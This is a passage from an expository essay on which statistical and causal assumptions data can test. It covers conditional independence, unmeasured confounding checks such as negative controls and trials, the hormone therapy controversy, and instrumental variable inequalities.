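The other reason is that Stone's theorem requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, while Belot considers arbitrary sequences. If the digits come from independent tosses of a coin, the share of ones settles down to the coin's bias with probability one. Yet the sequences in which this share settles down at all form a meagre set. Any finite beginning can continue with ones until they make up 90 percent of the digits, then with zeros until ones make up only 10 percent, and so on. Sequences that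 keep swinging like this are topologically typical. Stone's guarantee covers every distribution, but it still assumes independent draws from that distribution, which with probability one produce sequences that are exceptional by Belot's standard.

Even so, Belot's learners face a different obstacle from the one in causal inference. Any two different sequences differ at some digit, which a learner will eventually reach, but no amount of data can distinguish two data-equivalent causal models.

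### Do these theorems make learning unjustified?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think not. They point out that many standard methods need two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, which they call a model. One such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate that made the fewest mistakes on the data. With N candidates and n independent examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

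√( ln N / 2n )

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst candidate. So the investigator has a good reason to prefer the first method, whatever candidates they start with.

The candidates still need a justification. It may rest on earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit they cannot stop this regress, but they see it as the old philosophical problem of induction and deny that the no-free-lunch theorems make it worse.

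Much of this also applies to causal inference. If there is no unmeasured confounding, comparing patients who are alike on the measured confounders gives the right answer in the long run, while comparing unlike patients does not. Ibeling and Icard do not think causal inference is hopeless either, and suggest that their topological framework could help researchers assess alternative assumptions.

The bound of 1.9 points holds for every distribution, even if all 1,000 candidates are poor. The investigator can also use 10,000 fresh examples to estimate the chosen candidate's error to within 1.4 points with 95 percent confidence, so a poor choice of candidates shows up as poor predictions. But a false causal assumption, such as no unmeasured confounding in the model without effects, may never show up in fresh patient records.

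### Testing the assumptions of ordinary statistics

Statistical methods often assume more than independent sampling, and some of these further assumptions are also hard to test. One such assumption is conditional independence, and methods that search for causal structure in observational data rely on tests of it. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, among cases with the same value of Z, knowing X does not help predict Y.

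If Z is discrete, as when it records which of five clinics a patient attends, the investigator can look at each clinic separately. Boeken and colleagues confirm that some test then bounds the chance of wrongly rejecting conditional independence and, with enough data, detects any dependence. If Z is continuous, there may be only one patient at each exact value. For this case, Boeken and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters. Unless the investigator restricts the possible distributions, any test that wrongly rejects conditional independence with probability at most α also detects dependence with probability at most α, whatever form the dependence takes. A test with α = 0.05 is then no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

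The difficulty is related to Suppes and Zanotti's artificial common cause, the label that determines every other variable. Suppose Z is blood pressure, and we change each patient's value by a tiny amount so that no two are equal. The exact value of Z now identifies the patient and so determines both X and Y, which makes X and Y trivially independent given Z. Boeken and colleagues use this idea to prove that every distribution has conditionally independent distributions arbitrarily close to it.

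They also give an example, due to Steffen Lauritzen, that uses only normal distributions. Let C be a common cause with a variance of 1/2, and let X and Y each be the sum of C and a separate noise term, also with a variance of 1/2, so that their correlation is 1/2. Let Z = 2C/√n for some whole number n. Anyone who knows Z exactly also knows C, so X and Y are independent given Z. But the standard deviation of Z is √(2/n), which is only 0.0014 when n is a million. If our instrument cannot register such small differences, Z looks constant, and X and Y look dependent given Z. In the limit as n grows, Z is constant, and X and Y are dependent given Z.

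Boeken and colleagues strengthen Shah and Peters's result by dropping the bound on error. They show that, without restrictions, no finite-precision test converges to the right answer, because dependent distributions also come arbitrarily close to every distribution. A 2012 paper proposed a consistent test, but in 2021 other statisticians pointed out a mistake in its proof. Nobody yet knows whether assuming that the distribution has a probability density would be enough to make a consistent test possible.

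Conditional independence becomes testable again if we set a limit in advance on how fast the distribution of X can change as Z changes. Patients with nearly the same blood pressure must then have nearly the same distribution of X. Mathematicians call this condition equicontinuity because the same limit applies to every distribution under consideration. In Lauritzen's example, the average of X changes by √n/2 for each unit of Z, or by 500 when n is a million, so any fixed limit excludes these distributions once n is large enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that among the distributions within the limit, conditional independence is a closed hypothesis, and therefore refutable, at least when Z consists of finitely many numerical measurements. Limiting how fast the distribution of Y changes instead would also work.

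The limit is testable in the sense that it is also a closed hypothesis. If the distribution of X changes too fast, a test with enough data will detect this, with a bounded chance of a false alarm. But no test can verify that the limit holds everywhere. The distribution of X might jump within a narrow range of blood pressure that only one patient in a billion has, and almost no sample would include such a patient.

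Boeken and colleagues call the resulting test of conditional independence "assumption-free" because it tests the combined claim that X stays within the limit and is independent of Y given Z, against every other possibility. A rejection may therefore mean that X and Y are dependent given Z, or only that X changes too fast. To conclude that they are dependent, the investigator must still assume the limit holds. Someone unwilling to choose a single limit can assume that one of a countable list of limits holds. Boeken and colleagues show that a consistent test still exists in that case, but give no bound on its error.

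### Is there a causal counterpart?

A limit on how fast X changes is a claim about the distribution of the data, so any violation of it affects that distribution, but a causal assumption may be false without affecting the distribution at all.

Suppose, though, that data would eventually reveal any violation of some causal assumption, and that the assumption justified all counterfactual conclusions. By the same argument as for verifiable assumptions, it could be true only in models whose experimental facts belong to the meagre set, where experiments determine every counterfactual.

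The assumption that a disease is always fatal without treatment is of this kind, if treatment and survival are the only variables. It is the closest causal counterpart to the limit on how fast X changes, but it is much less useful. Few diseases are always fatal, whereas many quantities in medicine plausibly change gradually with blood pressure. More often, data can reveal some violations of a causal assumption but not others, as with the assumption that a drug never harms anyone.

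Nor does it help to assume that causes have gradual effects. In De Lara's example, Alice scored 5 at dose 4, which was 2.8 points below average, and the question was what she would have scored at dose 6. Imagine that each patient's score at dose d is

average at d + U cos θ(d) + V sin θ(d)

where U and V are independent, follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and differ from patient to patient, while θ rises smoothly from 0 at dose 4 to π at dose 6. At every dose, the scores follow the same bell curve as in the trial, and each patient's score changes smoothly with the dose. Yet Alice goes from 2.8 points below average to 2.8 points above it. If θ stays at 0 instead, she remains 2.8 points below. Gradual effects are therefore compatible with both of the original answers, 12.6 and 6.9.

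A limit of one point per unit of dose would rule out 12.6, since Alice could then score at most 7. But the limit would apply to how one patient's scores differ between doses, and each patient is scored at only one dose in a trial. A trial would refute the limit if average scores rose faster than it allows, but if they rose more slowly, some patients might still exceed it without affecting the results of any trial.

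The table compares prediction from independent examples with causal questions that the available data do not settle.

| | Prediction | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty | Some possible cases are not yet in the sample | Different models give the same distribution of the data |
| Without further assumptions, at a fixed sample size | Every learner does badly on some learnable target | Every estimate is far off in some model that fits the data |
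| Without further assumptions, as data accumulate | Error approaches the best possible, perhaps very slowly | The worst-case error never falls below a fixed amount |
| What further assumptions provide | A known rate of improvement | A single answer |
| How a wrong answer comes to light | In later cases | In a trial, if it concerns a policy; usually never, if it concerns what would have happened to an individual |
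| Whether data can expose a false assumption | Always, for a fixed limit on how fast a distribution changes | Only if the violation affects the distribution of the data |

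## No unmeasured confounding: what further data can and cannot check

Investigators who draw causal conclusions from records usually assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, as the investigator did in the drug example when comparing patients with the same blood pressure status. With X for the treatment and Z for the measured variables, it says that

(Y_0, Y_1) is independent of X given Z

In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) add the usual condition that every group of people with the same Z includes both treated and untreated members. If both conditions hold, the difference in average outcomes between the treated and untreated members of such a group is the average effect of the treatment on that group.

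### Why the records cannot test it

In the drug example, one in ten patients without hypertension take the drug, and 1.6 percent of them survive. The assumption implies that 1.6 percent of the other nine in ten would also have survived if they had taken it. But none of them took it, so a model in which half of them would have survived with the drug produces the same records.

The same is true of any records. We can build a model that satisfies the assumption by giving each person a Y_1 drawn at random from the outcomes of treated people with the same Z, and a Y_0 drawn at random from the outcomes of untreated people with the same Z, regardless of which treatment the person gets. We can build one that violates it by keeping everyone's observed outcome and changing the Y_1 of the untreated people, which nobody observes. The assumption therefore excludes no distribution of the records. An untreated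 person's Y_1 is in effect a missing entry in the data. Statisticians often assume that whether an entry is missing depends only on what the data set does contain, and in 1997 Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved a parallel result for that assumption.

The records can neither verify nor refute the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (Kim, Bhattacharya and Bradley, 2026) builds this limit into a statistical method. The analyst states a probability, say 70 percent, that this assumption and three other standard ones all hold. The observed data give no evidence about whether they do, so the probability remains the analyst's judgement.

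### Comparison with a trial

A randomised trial supplies some of the information missing from observational records. Liu and Xie estimate the effect separately from a trial and from observational data, adjusting for the measured variables. They then resample both data sets many times to see whether chance could explain the difference between the estimates.

This requires the effect to be the same in both populations, which it will be if the trial's participants are a random sample of the people in the records. A trial can then expose confounding. Suppose that half of the untreated patients without hypertension would have lived with the drug. A trial among patients without hypertension would find that 45 percent survive with the drug, whereas only 1.6 percent of such patients who took it in the records survived. The hypothesis that Y_1 is independent of X given Z amounts to an exact equality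 between two measurable rates. As with the fairness of a coin, an investigator can refute this equality or verify that it holds to within a chosen margin. The same is true of the corresponding hypothesis for Y_0, and the average effect requires only these two hypotheses.

Liu and Xie tried their test on data from a 1980s Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They set aside 200 pupils as the trial and made an artificial observational study from the rest by dropping some pupils according to their test scores and the location of their school. When they left location out of the analysis, small classes appeared to raise scores by 24.65 points in the trial and 41.39 in the observational data, and the test detected the discrepancy. When they included location, the estimates were 25.38 and 29.64, which did not differ significantly.

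Liu and Xie's description of how they dropped pupils implies that their second analysis has unmeasured confounding, though they treat it as having none. In urban and suburban schools, they kept every pupil from the regular classes but only the higher-scoring half of those from small classes. In rural and inner-city schools, they kept every pupil from the small classes but only the lower-scoring half of those from regular classes. This would make small classes look more effective than they are at every location, so adjusting for location would not correct the bias. If they applied the rule as described, the data passed the test even though the assumption was false. Passing the test is weak evidence for the assumption because the trial had only 200 pupils.

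An investigator who compared only overall averages could miss confounding in observational records, even with a huge trial to check them against. If the records overstated a drug's benefit by ten points among men and understated it by ten points among an equal number of women, the errors would cancel and the averages would match.

The effect may also differ between the people in the trial and those in the records. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) describes earlier tests by Hussain and colleagues (2022, 2023) that compare estimates from several studies. These tests assume transportability, that is, that effects carry over from one population to another. If the estimates disagree, either transportability or an assumption behind one of the estimates is false. If they agree, the investigator has learned about the patients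 and outcomes that the studies share. But someone who already has a trial mostly wants observational data for what the trial left out, such as older patients or longer follow-up. Physicians may treat older patients on the basis of signs they ignore in younger ones, and the comparison would not reveal this.

### Outcomes that the treatment cannot affect

Older people who get a flu vaccine die less often during the influenza season than those who do not. The vaccine cannot prevent influenza deaths before the season starts, so if vaccinated people also die less often then, something else must explain that earlier difference. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) applied this check to 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

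| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospitalisation for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The vaccine seemed to work best when influenza was not circulating, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in patients' medical records did not help, because it moved the estimates further from 1 in every period.

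Deaths before the season serve here as a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that otherwise has the same causes as the outcome of interest. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out the general method in 2010. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes how epidemiologists use negative controls both to detect bias and to adjust for it.

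A failed check shows that the treatment affects the control outcome, that something unmeasured confounds the two, or both. In the influenza study, the vaccine is very unlikely to have affected the control outcome, so the evidence of confounding is strong. The check does not settle how much the vaccine helps, because that depends on the size of the bias during the season. If the bias had been as large then as before the season, the vaccine would have multiplied the risk of death by 0.56/0.39, or 1.4, which is hard to believe. The bias presumably faded over the months. If it was halfway between its values before and after the season (about 0.54 on a ratio scale), the vaccine made almost no difference to deaths. If it faded faster, the vaccine saved lives. The study does not show how fast it faded during the season.

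A later study by Michael Jackson and colleagues, published in 2008 and reported by the medical news outlet MDedge, used the same kind of check. Vaccinated people had a 40 percent lower risk of pneumonia before the influenza season, so the unadjusted comparison failed. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which people were frail or sick, so the adjusted comparison passed. This makes their adjustment more credible, but it can't rule out causes that operate only during the season. For example, if vaccinated people also avoid crowded rooms when influenza is circulating, they will catch it less often, and a comparison made before the season would not show this.

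### Differences between hospitals

An investigator without a trial or a suitable control outcome may still have records from many hospitals. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) describes a test of whether one patient's treatment helps predict the outcome of another patient at the same hospital.

Suppose frail patients are more likely to get a drug and more likely to die, nobody records frailty, and some hospitals have more frail patients than others. If we learn that one patient got the drug, we have some reason to think the hospital has many frail patients. Another patient there is then more likely to be frail, and so more likely to die, even if we already know whether the second patient got the drug. If frailty affected only the treatment or only the outcome, knowing the first patient's treatment would not help us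 predict the second patient's outcome once we knew the second patient's treatment.

The 2025 paper by Karlsson and Krijthe looks for the same pattern in regression coefficients. In a simplified version of their model, a patient at hospital s receives a dose X and has an outcome Y, where

- X = a_s + U + noise
- Y = b_s + cX + gU + noise

U is the unmeasured confounder, c is the effect of the dose, and g is the effect of U on the outcome. The typical dose a_s and the baseline outcome b_s vary between hospitals. If U and the noise in the first equation both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then patients who receive dose X have an average U of (X − a_s)/2. Their average outcome is therefore

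(b_s − g·a_s/2) + (c + g/2)·X

The slope is wrong by g/2, but data from a single hospital cannot reveal this because c is unknown. The intercept also depends on the typical dose, so the test estimates the typical dose and the intercept for each hospital and checks whether they are correlated. If a_s and b_s vary independently across hospitals, a correlation shows that g is not zero.

The added assumption is that hospitals' treatment practices vary independently of whatever else affects their patients' outcomes. Better-funded hospitals might give higher doses and also have better nursing. The intercept would then rise with the typical dose even without confounding at any hospital, and the test would give a false alarm. Karlsson and Krijthe accept that a failed test may mean confounding, this kind of dependence, or both.

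They consider a passed check more informative, because such dependence "can only cause false positives". But dependence can also hide confounding. If b_s happens to equal a constant plus g·a_s/2, every hospital has the same intercept, and the test detects no confounding although every slope is wrong. Their 2022 theorem rules out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, and they acknowledge that neither faithfulness nor the independence of the mechanisms can be tested. The method also can't detect confounding if neither prescribing nor the distribution of the confounder varies between hospitals. Investigators can partly check this by seeing whether prescribing varies.

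Karlsson and Krijthe's method does improve on a simpler test, which checks whether outcomes differ between hospitals among patients who had the same treatment. That test is valid if the hospital is an instrument, affecting outcomes only through treatment. In a simulation of 500 environments with 100 people each and no confounding, the simpler test gave more false alarms as they made the outcome mechanism vary more between environments, while their own test kept false alarms to 5 percent.

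They also used data on American twins born between 1989 and 1991, treating the states of birth as environments. They simulated the treatments and outcomes from the twins' real characteristics, so they knew that there were exactly five confounders. The 2025 test detected confounding more often than rival methods when given only some of the five, and it gave false alarms less than 5 percent of the time when given all of them. But the test used the right form of equation here, and in another simulation, fitting straight lines to curved relationships pushed false alarms above 5 percent.

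### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which users of combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times non-users' risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of the combined therapy in more than 16,000 women, reported 1.29 times the risk (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

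The obvious explanation was confounding, since women who take hormones may be healthier or more careful about their health. Toh and Manson (2013), in *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data*, list three others:

- Most of the earlier studies examined oestrogen alone, while this trial tested oestrogen with progestin.
- Hormones may protect younger women whose arteries are still healthy but trigger heart attacks in older women with advanced disease.
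- The trial measured the effect of starting therapy, whether or not a woman kept taking it, while most observational studies compared current users with non-users.

The last difference matters because the extra risk comes early. *Point*, an article on study design, explains that most current users were past the first years of use when the observational studies began to follow them. If a woman had a heart attack soon after starting hormones and then stopped taking them, the studies might not count her as a case, or might count her as a case among the non-users.

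In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit, as a sequence of trials. They compared women who started combined therapy with eligible women who did not, counting heart disease from that point on. Toh and Manson compared the results with those of the Women's Health Initiative. Each figure is a hazard ratio, the rate of heart disease among women who started hormones divided by the rate among the others, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

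| | Women's Health Initiative trial | Nurses' Health Study, re-analysed |
|---|---|---|
| All women, whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| First two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
| After two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
| Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
| 10 years or more since menopause | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

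The apparent protection has largely disappeared, and both studies show a higher rate in the first two years. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining discrepancy.

The original disagreement therefore did not show that the observational studies had unmeasured confounding. Investigators could expect the results to agree only if there was no such confounding, the treatments were the same, the effect was the same in both groups of women, and both designs measured the same effect. The disagreement showed that at least one of these four assumptions was false, but not which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point in 1906 about experiments in physics, which test a hypothesis only together with everything else the prediction relies on.

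The re-analysis was more informative than the disagreement alone because it changed the study design, and much of the gap closed. This is good evidence that the original design caused part of the gap, but much weaker evidence that confounding was absent. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals for all women suggests that the nurses' hazard ratio could be from 40 percent below the trial's to 9 percent above it. A moderate bias from healthier women choosing hormones would fit easily within that range.

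Even the timing explanation depends on an assumption about confounding. An earlier trial, in women who already had heart disease, found a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* warns that comparing separate periods loses the benefit of randomisation. If hormones cause early heart attacks in the most vulnerable women, the women still free of heart attacks in the hormone group will be less vulnerable, on average, than those in the placebo group. Hormones could then appear protective in later years even if they had no protective effect.

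### Whether more checks can settle the matter

An investigator might try to test the added assumptions too. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines a common check of a related assumption, that the same physical condition leads to the same outcomes at every hospital. The check is whether patients with similar records have the same outcomes everywhere. In one example, outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals even though the biology is identical, because similar records conceal different mixes of patients. Shahin and colleagues prove that whenever biology is the same everywhere but the check fails, a model in which biology differs would produce the same data. Passing the check doesn't establish that biology is the same either.

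Further measurements can help. Two laboratory tests with independent errors can settle whether biology is the same if the relevant condition is either present or absent, all patients get both tests, and the hospitals have different mixes of patients. But the investigator then has to assume that the errors are independent. Checks of no unmeasured confounding likewise tend to add assumptions that need support from somewhere else.

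An investigator can stop this regress by tossing a coin to decide which patients join a randomised trial and which choose their own treatment. The two groups then come from the same population by design, and with enough patients the investigator can verify that any confounding of the average effect is below a chosen margin. But the trial has already measured the effect for these patients, so nobody needs the assumption for them. The assumption would be useful for patients in another city or ten years later, but the coin toss does not show that those patients resemble the ones in the study.

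Passed checks can still be good evidence of no unmeasured confounding, especially if they rely on different added assumptions, because a hidden confounder would have to go undetected by every check. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely that is. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance of no unmeasured confounding, and that unconfounded data would pass a certain check 95 percent of the time. If confounded data would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of no unmeasured confounding to 83 percent. If confounded data would pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 54 percent. The investigator has to estimate this rate from what is known about the disease and the physicians, because it can't be learned from the check itself.

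## Instrumental variables: an assumption that data can refute but not confirm

Investigators can sometimes learn about an effect despite unmeasured confounding. Suppose a coin toss assigns each patient in a trial to a drug or to no drug, but some do not comply. Some patients assigned to the drug stop taking it when they feel ill, and some assigned to no drug get it elsewhere. Comparing those who took the drug with those who did not would reintroduce confounding. But the assignment is still random, and it affects whether many patients take the drug.

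Let Z be the assignment, X the treatment a patient takes and Y survival, each coded 1 or 0. The assignment is a valid instrument if it affects survival only through the treatment taken and shares no unmeasured cause with survival. Pearl, in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (1995), writes this as two equations,

- X = g(Z, U)
- Y = h(X, U)

where U stands for all the unobserved factors and is independent of Z. The second equation leaves out Z because the assignment has no effect of its own on survival.

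The usual estimate divides the assignment's effect on survival by its effect on the share of patients who take the drug. Monotonicity is the assumption that no patient does the opposite of what they are told. Under this assumption, the estimate gives the average effect among compliers, the patients who take the drug if and only if the coin assigns them to it. Without monotonicity, a valid instrument generally gives only bounds on the drug's effect.

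Data can verify that an instrument affects the treatment, but the instrument's validity depends on the unobserved variable U. Economists therefore long thought that validity had no testable consequences, until Pearl showed that it has one.

### Pearl's inequality

Consider two groups of patients. Those in the first would go without the drug and die if assigned to no drug. Those in the second would go without the drug and live if assigned to the drug. If the instrument is valid, nobody belongs to both groups, because a patient's outcome without the drug is the same whatever the assignment. The two groups together therefore make up at most the whole population. Since a coin decides the assignment, each group's share of the population equals its share of the arm in which we can observe it, so

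P(X = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 1) ≤ 1

Exchanging the two outcomes, or replacing "without the drug" with "with the drug", gives three more inequalities of the same kind. Pearl combines them into a rule. For each treatment, the larger of the two arms' shares of patients who took it and died, plus the larger of the two arms' shares who took it and lived, must not exceed one.

This invented trial breaks the rule:

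| Percentage of each arm | Assigned to no drug | Assigned to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Went without it and died | 70 | 10 |
| Went without it and lived | 20 | 50 |
| Took it and died | 5 | 15 |
| Took it and lived | 5 | 25 |

For patients who went without the drug, the larger shares are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2, so at least 20 percent of patients would have to belong to both groups. If the coin toss was fair, these patients go without the drug whatever their assignment, but live if assigned to it and die if not. The assignment must therefore affect them directly. Pearl suggests that this could happen through psychological aversion to treatment, for example. If a good placebo rules out direct effects, the violation instead means that the assignment was not random.

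The rule is violated when the sum is strictly greater than one, so an investigator can verify a violation with a bounded chance of error. Pearl compares his rule to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which also identifies correlations that no hidden common cause can explain.

### An invalid instrument that passes

Now suppose that the drug is useless, but nurses know who is assigned to it and visit those patients more often. The extra care raises survival from 40 to 70 percent. Ten percent of one arm and 60 percent of the other take the drug, regardless of prognosis.

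| Percentage of each arm | Assigned to no drug | Assigned to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Went without it and died | 54 | 12 |
| Went without it and lived | 36 | 28 |
| Took it and died | 6 | 18 |
| Took it and lived | 4 | 42 |

The sums are 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90 for patients without the drug and 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60 for those with it, so the trial satisfies Pearl's rule. The usual estimate divides the 30-point difference in survival by the 50-point difference in uptake. An investigator who trusted the instrument would therefore conclude that a useless drug raises compliers' survival by 60 percentage points.

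A model with a valid instrument gives the same table. Suppose 10 percent of patients always take the drug, 40 percent never do and 50 percent comply. We can see how the always-takers fare with the drug in the no-drug arm (4 live, 6 die) and how the never-takers fare without it in the drug arm (28 live, 12 die). Subtracting these from the figures for patients who had the same treatment in the other arm leaves the compliers. With the drug, 38 of them live and 12 die, and without it, 8 live and 42 die. The drug is powerful in this model and useless in the other, but we could not distinguish the two even with unlimited data on assignment, treatment and survival.

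Pearl's rule would not detect the effect of the nurses' care even if that care saved everyone assigned to the drug, since the larger sum would then be 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94. So the inequality is refutable in Genin and Kelly's sense, but the validity of the instrument, strictly speaking, is not, because that would require a test that eventually detects every invalid instrument, and data can reveal only some of them.

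### Kitagawa's test

*A Test for Instrument Validity* (Kitagawa, 2015) develops a stricter test for treatments with two values. The test assumes monotonicity as well as validity. Monotonicity means that anyone who would take the drug when assigned to the no-drug arm would also take it when assigned to the drug arm. Under both assumptions, the share of patients who take the drug and live cannot be smaller in the drug arm than in the no-drug arm, and neither can the share who take it and die. Similarly, the share who go without the drug and live cannot be smaller in the no-drug arm, and neither can the share who go without it and die.

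The test checks whether any subtraction like the one above produces a negative number of compliers. In the first trial, the compliers who would live without the drug come to 20 − 50 = −30 percent of patients. In the trial with the nurses, a large enough sample would lead to rejection only if the extra care raised survival above 90 percent.

No test of the same assumptions could use more of the information in these data. *Testing Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions* (Mourifié and Wan, 2014) proves that any distribution satisfying these inequalities fits some model in which the instrument is valid and monotonicity holds. Kitagawa's *Supplement to "A Test for Instrument Validity"* (2015) proves that any such distribution also fits a model in which the instrument is invalid. In that model, everyone in the drug arm would have made the same choice under either assignment, and everyone in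 the other arm would have chosen differently under the opposite assignment. Such a pattern is not credible when a coin toss decides the assignment, but the coin toss does not rule out the problem involving the nurses.

Economists have applied these inequalities to several well-known instruments. Joshua Angrist used eligibility for the military draft to study how service affects later earnings, and David Card used growing up near a college to study the returns to schooling. Angrist and William Evans used the sex of a couple's first two children, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Mourifié and Wan tested all three instruments. In *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates*, Carr and Kitagawa (2021) tested the college and sibling-sex instruments and two others.

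| Instrument | Treatment | Mourifié and Wan | Carr and Kitagawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft eligibility | Military service | Not rejected | Not tested |
| College nearby | Schooling | Rejected for non-black men in southern metropolitan areas | Not rejected |
| First two children of the same sex | Family size | Not rejected | Rejected at the 10 percent level for some settings of the test |
| British school-leaving age | Schooling | Not tested | Rejected at all conventional levels |
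| Slope of the land | Electrification | Not tested | Not rejected |

The two tests of the college instrument differ in how they handle background characteristics. Families near colleges differ from other families, so the instrument may be valid only among people with similar backgrounds. A test that leaves out some of these characteristics may wrongly reject it. Carr and Kitagawa note that earlier tests, including Kitagawa's own test of the college instrument, used only some of Card's background variables because using them all took too much computation.

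Carr and Kitagawa had to assume that potential outcomes depend linearly on background characteristics to include them all. Their rejection of the school-leaving age as an instrument could therefore mean that the instrument is invalid, that monotonicity fails or that the relationship isn't linear. Shahin and colleagues recommend reporting their comparisons between hospitals as tests of a joint hypothesis, and the same advice would suit tests of instruments.

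Violations can also occur only in a subgroup and not show up in the population as a whole. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* describes an automated search for such violations. It assumes that the instrument is as good as random, on the grounds that the most controversial assumption in practice is usually that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome.

### Why the number of treatment values matters

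Pearl's rule can expose a direct effect of the assignment only through people who would take the same treatment in either arm. For a given treatment, the sum in the rule cannot exceed the combined shares of the two arms who take it. In a trial with perfect compliance, nobody would take the same treatment in either arm, so no direct effect, however large, could violate the rule. If the treatment comes in ten doses, each taken by a tenth of each arm, no sum can exceed 0.2.

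Bonet's *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (2001) counts extreme cases to show how the restrictions weaken as the number of treatments grows. In these cases, everyone in an arm takes the same treatment and has the same outcome. With two arms, two outcomes and n treatments, 4n² such results are possible. A valid instrument rules out only the 2n results in which both arms take the same treatment but have opposite outcomes. That is one result in four with two treatments, one in 20 with ten and one in 200 with a hundred.

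Pearl conjectured that when the treatment is continuous, the instrumental variable assumptions place no restriction on the data. Suppose that doses are spread evenly between 0 and 10 milligrams in both arms, but everyone in the first arm dies and everyone in the second lives. A construction that Pearl credits to Steffen Lauritzen gives a model with a valid instrument that produces these data, even though they look like overwhelming evidence of a direct effect. Each patient has a hidden number U, spread evenly between 0 and 10. The patient takes U milligrams in the first arm and U + 5 in the second, or U − 5 if U + 5 would exceed 10. A patient with U = 2 takes 2 milligrams in the first arm or 7 in the second, and one with U = 9 takes 9 or 4.

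The model reproduces the data if each patient would die at the first dose and live at the second. Survival depends only on the dose and U, as validity requires. Because the dose and U together determine the arm, any effect of the arm can be modeled as an effect of the dose.

Bonet proved the conjecture for instruments and outcomes with finitely many values, and Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved it in general. If no single dose has a positive probability in either arm, every distribution of the data could have come from a valid instrument. A test that rejects valid instruments at most 5 percent of the time therefore rejects invalid ones at most 5 percent of the time, even with infinite data. Shah and Peters's result about conditional independence sets the same limit on a test's power at each sample size, but it does not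 rely on different models producing the same distribution of data.

Modest further assumptions make validity testable again. In the example, patients with U above 5 take less of the drug in the second arm. If moving to the second arm could never lower anyone's dose, identical distributions of doses would mean that nobody's dose changed, and the difference in survival would refute validity. Gunsilius shows that assuming continuity can also make validity testable. If a slightly different value of the instrument changes doses only slightly, and a slightly different dose changes outcomes only slightly, outcomes should not jump as a valid instrument varies. But Gunsilius expects practical tests based on either assumption alone to have little power.

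An investigator could instead record only whether patients took any of the drug, which reduces the treatment to two values. But assignment might then affect survival by changing how much they take, so an instrument that is valid for the dose may not be valid for the simplified treatment.

More values of the instrument, by contrast, add restrictions, and Pearl's rule does not capture all of them. Bonet's counterexample has a treatment with two values and an instrument with three. In one version of it, patients receive one of three letters at random:

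- After the first letter, half go without the drug and live, and half take it and live.
- After the second, half go without the drug and die, and half take it and live.
- After the third, half go without the drug and live, and half take it and die.

Both of Pearl's sums equal one, so the data pass his test, but no valid instrument could produce these data. If the instrument were valid, the letter would affect survival only through the drug. The half of the patients who go without the drug and live after the first letter therefore cannot overlap with the half who go without it and die after the second, so together they make up the whole population. Each half takes the drug and lives after the other of these two letters, so everyone would live with the drug. But after the third letter, half of the patients take the drug and die.

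### Tests with three answers

Some data rule out a valid instrument, while other data leave the question open. When a test has only two verdicts, readers can easily mistake "not rejected" for "valid". The tests of Bhadane and colleagues avoid this by including a third verdict, "unidentifiable".

Whether a good test of this kind exists depends on three sets of distributions: those compatible only with yes, those compatible only with no, and those compatible with both. Each set must be a countable union of closed sets if the chance of the right verdict is to approach one as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution is. If the investigator also wants to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below a chosen bound in large samples whenever the true distribution belongs to a particular set, that set must be closed. Bhadane and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient as well as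 necessary, at least when the possible distributions form a compact set, as they do for variables with finitely many values. They also show that running two ordinary tests in sequence is always enough to build such a test.

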